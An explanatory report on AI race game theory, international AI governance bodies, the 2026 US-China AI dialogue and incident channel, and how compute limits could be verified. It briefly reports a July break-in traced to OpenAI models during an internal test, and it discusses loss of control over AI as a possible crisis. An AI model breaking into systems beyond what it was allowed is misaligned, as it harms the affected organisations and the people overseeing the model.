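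Verification can change the result. Suppose the two sides agree to slow down, and inspectors can catch cheating early enough for the other side to race as well. A side that cheats gets 1 if it is caught and 5 if it isn't. If the chance of being caught is *q*, cheating is worth 5 − 4*q* on average, which is less than the 4 from keeping the agreement whenever *q* is above 25%. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they miss some of it, but they have to catch it before the cheating side has gained much.

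With a loss of 20, each side does best by copying the other. A gets 3 by slowing with B and only 2 by racing alone, but if B races, A does better by racing too. A should therefore slow if it thinks B is more likely than not to slow. A visible first step, such as letting evaluators in, could make that belief reasonable.

If both sides expect a loss of 40, each does better by slowing whatever the other does, and they don't need an agreement. If A expects a loss of 40 and B expects only 10, A slows and B races. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at zero, as Trump seems to, will always race in this game, since 8 is better than 5 and 5 is better than 2. He and Amodei could agree on the logic and still choose differently because they estimate the risk differently.

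The table simplifies the real situation in several ways. There are more than two developers, and if each new racer adds less danger than the one before, each has less reason to hold back. Governments and companies also choose separately, so a president can want to race while a company delays. The game has only one round, whereas real developers could slow a little, see whether others follow, and then decide again. The game also assumes that A can't hold B back by slowing, although ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that American companies might hold Chinese ones back this way.

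The table also doesn't count what people lose if medical advances arrive later, which matters a great deal to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. It assumes that slower development is safer, which is true only if developers use the extra time well. Most of the people a disaster would hurt aren't players, so a developer that counts only its own losses will race in cases where everyone else would want it to slow down.

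## International agreements and the US-China channel

A slowdown covering both American and Chinese developers would need an agreement between their governments and a way for each to check that the other was keeping it. No such agreement exists, and most of what officials call international AI governance is more modest.

### Science, principles, crisis communication and limits

International cooperation on AI risk covers four activities. Governments can share science by having experts from many countries assess the evidence together. They can agree on principles for how developers and governments ought to behave, while leaving each country to decide how to act on them. They can set up crisis communication so that officials can explain an accident to a rival before the rival mistakes it for an attack. They can also agree to binding limits, which forbid something and make governments answerable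 if they allow it.

| Activity | Body or text | Members | Powers | Latest output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science | International AI Safety Report | Advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU | None | Second edition, February 2026 |
| Shared science | UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | May not prescribe policy | First annual report, due in July 2026 |
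| Shared principles | OECD AI Principles | Nearly 50 governments, including the EU | None | Revised text, May 2024 |
| Shared principles | G7 code of conduct for AI developers | Seven rich democracies and the EU | None; companies follow it by choice | Public reporting scheme, since 2025 |
| Crisis communication | US-China incident channel | The two governments | Exchange of messages | Agreement to create it, September 2026 |
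| Binding limits | Council of Europe convention on AI | Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan | Binds states that ratify it; no fines | Treaty text and a method for assessing risk, both 2024 |

The two scientific bodies overlap, but Bengio's report has covered frontier models for longer, while the UN panel can claim to speak for more countries. The panel's remit excludes military AI.

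The OECD's 2024 revision of its AI Principles added that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks undue harm. The G7 code of conduct asks developers to test advanced systems and report incidents. The OECD now publishes companies' own unaudited accounts of how they follow the code.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. Countries that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law from harmful uses of AI, and must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. They can exempt national security activities, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It also generally exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights. None of the bodies or texts in the table limits how capable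 a model a company may train.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The international summits have mostly produced shared principles, and their names reflect how their focus has changed. Britain held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

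In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and to discuss proposals in Paris. The Paris summit set no such thresholds. About 60 countries, including China, signed its declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety.

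Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It deals mainly with access to AI, skills and economic benefits, and its commitments are voluntary. It probably won wide support partly because it commits its endorsers to little. The shift in focus partly avoided the subject of safety, but it also reflected the concerns of poorer countries, many of which had no say at Bletchley and worry more about being left without the technology. Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027.

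Campaigners have tried to refocus governments on the dangers of AI. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including several Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments seem nowhere near an agreement.

### China's proposed organisation and the American objection to the UN

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. China wants it to help countries coordinate their AI strategies and standards and to spread the technology to developing countries, which would make it closer to a development agency than an inspectorate. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators concluded that Washington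 had sought AI talks because it feared losing the AI race.

China also supports a central role for the UN, where every country has a vote in the General Assembly, but the United States opposes this. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation".

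The administration argues that international bodies favour burdensome rules and give Chinese companies a chance to shape standards for surveillance. It also has less to gain from a treaty than most governments do. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) point out in the Chatham House study *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* that the United States can regulate its own companies whenever it chooses. The panel the United States voted against can only write reports. The worry that countries without frontier developers could outvote the two that have nearly all of them is fair, but it applies to a global regulator.

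### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

The two countries therefore deal with each other directly. They agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026 (South China Morning Post, 2026). Diplomats and technology officials led an earlier round in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden, but trade negotiators now run the talks. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the trade teams already meet often and have a stable channel, and they will probably concentrate on export controls and the governance of models. The arrangement is practical, but either side can now more easily trade a safety measure for a concession on chips.

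Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led the first round of AI discussions in September, during trade talks in the United States. Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September the two governments announced the results. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) lists a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

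The governments did not agree on any shared safety rules. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) compares both readouts and finds nothing in the arrangements that either side could enforce or verify. China's readout adds that the countries can jointly prevent misuse of AI and that AI must stay under human control. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, according to CBS News. He put the American lead at a year or more, well above Epoch AI's estimate.

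War on the Rocks compares the arrangements to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps that made each side less likely to misread the other. For example, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, without limiting either side's weapons. An AI channel could also help prevent misunderstandings. If American AI agents got into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would want to know quickly whether the US government had sent them.

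The July break-in shows why that question might be hard to answer: OpenAI didn't publicly identify its own models until five days after Hugging Face's announcement. If the victim had been Chinese and Beijing had called on the first day, American officials might not have had an answer. A channel between governments works much better if companies must promptly report incidents to their own government, but no US federal rule requires this.

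A channel between the two governments also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks who will sit at each end of the new channel and whether an "incident" includes a stolen model or a market crash. The published statements don't settle either point.

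### What happened in November

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would be or when the countries would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That promise is broader than the countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included the new promise.

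The separate dialogue between officials was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. By early December neither government appeared to have confirmed that the meeting took place or published any result. The officials may have met privately, but the dialogue has produced no known agreement beyond those of September.

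The military talks are better documented. Defence officials discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and another group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters between the two militaries. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that a promised memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

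### What inspectors could count

A binding limit has to apply to something that inspectors can find and measure. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model beyond 10²⁶ FLOP until it had passed certain safety tests. Inspectors would have to check how much compute had gone into training the model and whether it had passed the tests before crossing that threshold.

| Object | What inspectors could check | What they could miss |
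|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory output, sales and serial numbers | Smuggled chips and secret stockpiles |
| Data centres | Buildings, power supply and cooling | Smaller sites, and what the computers are doing |
| Training runs | Developers' records, compared with data from the chips | Runs on undeclared chips |
| Research ideas, copied weights and internal use | Staff interviews and whistleblowers' reports | Most of it |

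Chips are the best starting point because very few factories can make the most advanced ones. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to go beyond counting chips and check training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep a record of every large run, and inspectors would check whether snapshots from a random sample of chips matched a declared run.

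The sample can be surprisingly small. If a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 20,000 of them for a forbidden run, each randomly chosen chip has a 2% chance of being one of the 20,000. The chance that a sample of 150 includes at least one is:

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%

But this works only for registered chips. If the 20,000 chips were in an undeclared building, inspectors would not find them by sampling the declared ones. At 40% of their top speed, 20,000 H200s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months and need roughly 30 megawatts of power. The largest data centres are hard to hide, but a violator might need only a fairly ordinary one like this, and a satellite photograph would not reveal whether it was training a model or hosting a website.

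The problem grows as developers learn to get more from each calculation, because the limit on training compute then has to fall. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a low limit would be harder to evade, but it would subject many universities and ordinary companies to inspection.

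*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several of these checks at once. However, engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices.

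Secrecy is the main political obstacle to verifying compliance. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China can't accept outside access to its models' weights and training processes, and American companies guard theirs closely too. A device that confirmed compliance without revealing anything else would help, but each side would distrust one the other had designed. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a chip it made for the Chinese market. A bill now before the US Congress would require a way to track exported chips, which is unlikely to reduce China's suspicion.

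A limit on large training runs therefore seems verifiable in principle, though probably not this year or next. Verifying rules on what researchers may study, or on how a company uses a model internally, would depend much more on trustworthy insiders. This gap is serious because the July break-in came from an internal test.

### Nuclear inspectors and airline regulators

People who favour an AI treaty often cite nuclear agreements as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear sites for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors watch the destruction of missiles under a 1987 treaty, which shows that even bitter rivals can accept intrusive checks. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are a physical bottleneck that governments can track.

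But uranium can't be copied like software, and far fewer businesses depend on it than on computing. Even with these advantages, inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and North Korea left the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The 1987 treaty also came more than four decades after the first atomic bomb.

In aviation, a UN agency sets common safety standards, and each country certifies its own airlines and aircraft. The United States can restrict airlines from a country whose regulator falls short of those standards. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for civilian AI, in which an international body would assess countries' regulators and members would refuse AI products from countries that failed. The system would avoid sending foreign inspectors into every company, and its incentive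 to comply would be market access, which even middle-sized countries can offer.

The comparison with aviation is weakest for the most dangerous AI risks. Aircraft have to land somewhere, so they are easier to police than model weights, which can cross a border unseen. Engineers also know in detail what makes an aircraft safe, partly because they have studied a century of crashes, and no government thinks unsafe airliners would give it an advantage over its rivals. Aviation's practice of investigating accidents across borders and publishing the lessons would transfer to AI much more easily, and governments could start doing this before they agreed on any limit.

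### Does it take a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that better summits or clearer principles can end the deadlock. They think rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis, such as a financial collapse or a loss of control over AI, makes inaction unacceptable. They cite the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to agreement on international safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. They want governments to prepare for such a crisis by drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines and giving testing institutes a formal role in emergencies.

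Chernobyl supports the advice about preparation particularly well. Within five months of the disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, helped by an existing agency and guidelines it had already written. Chernobyl is weaker evidence that a crisis produces strong limits, because a broader nuclear safety convention followed only in 1994 and relies on countries reviewing one another's reports, with no penalties.

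The events of 2026 only partly fit the theory. The United States and China agreed in May to hold talks on AI, before the July break-in, so that agreement evidently didn't require a disaster. The first round of talks and the agreement on an incident channel followed the break-in, and the channel is about as modest as the damage was. A larger accident might produce a larger agreement, but it could also make things worse if one country mistook it for an attack. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning.

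The theory is also little help against existential risk. A useful crisis would have to be bad enough to change governments' minds but mild enough for them to recover from, and nobody can choose its size. The practical advice doesn't depend on waiting for a crisis, though. Washington and Beijing could now define an incident, name the people who will answer the calls and rehearse an exchange of messages. None of these steps would slow down either country's developers.
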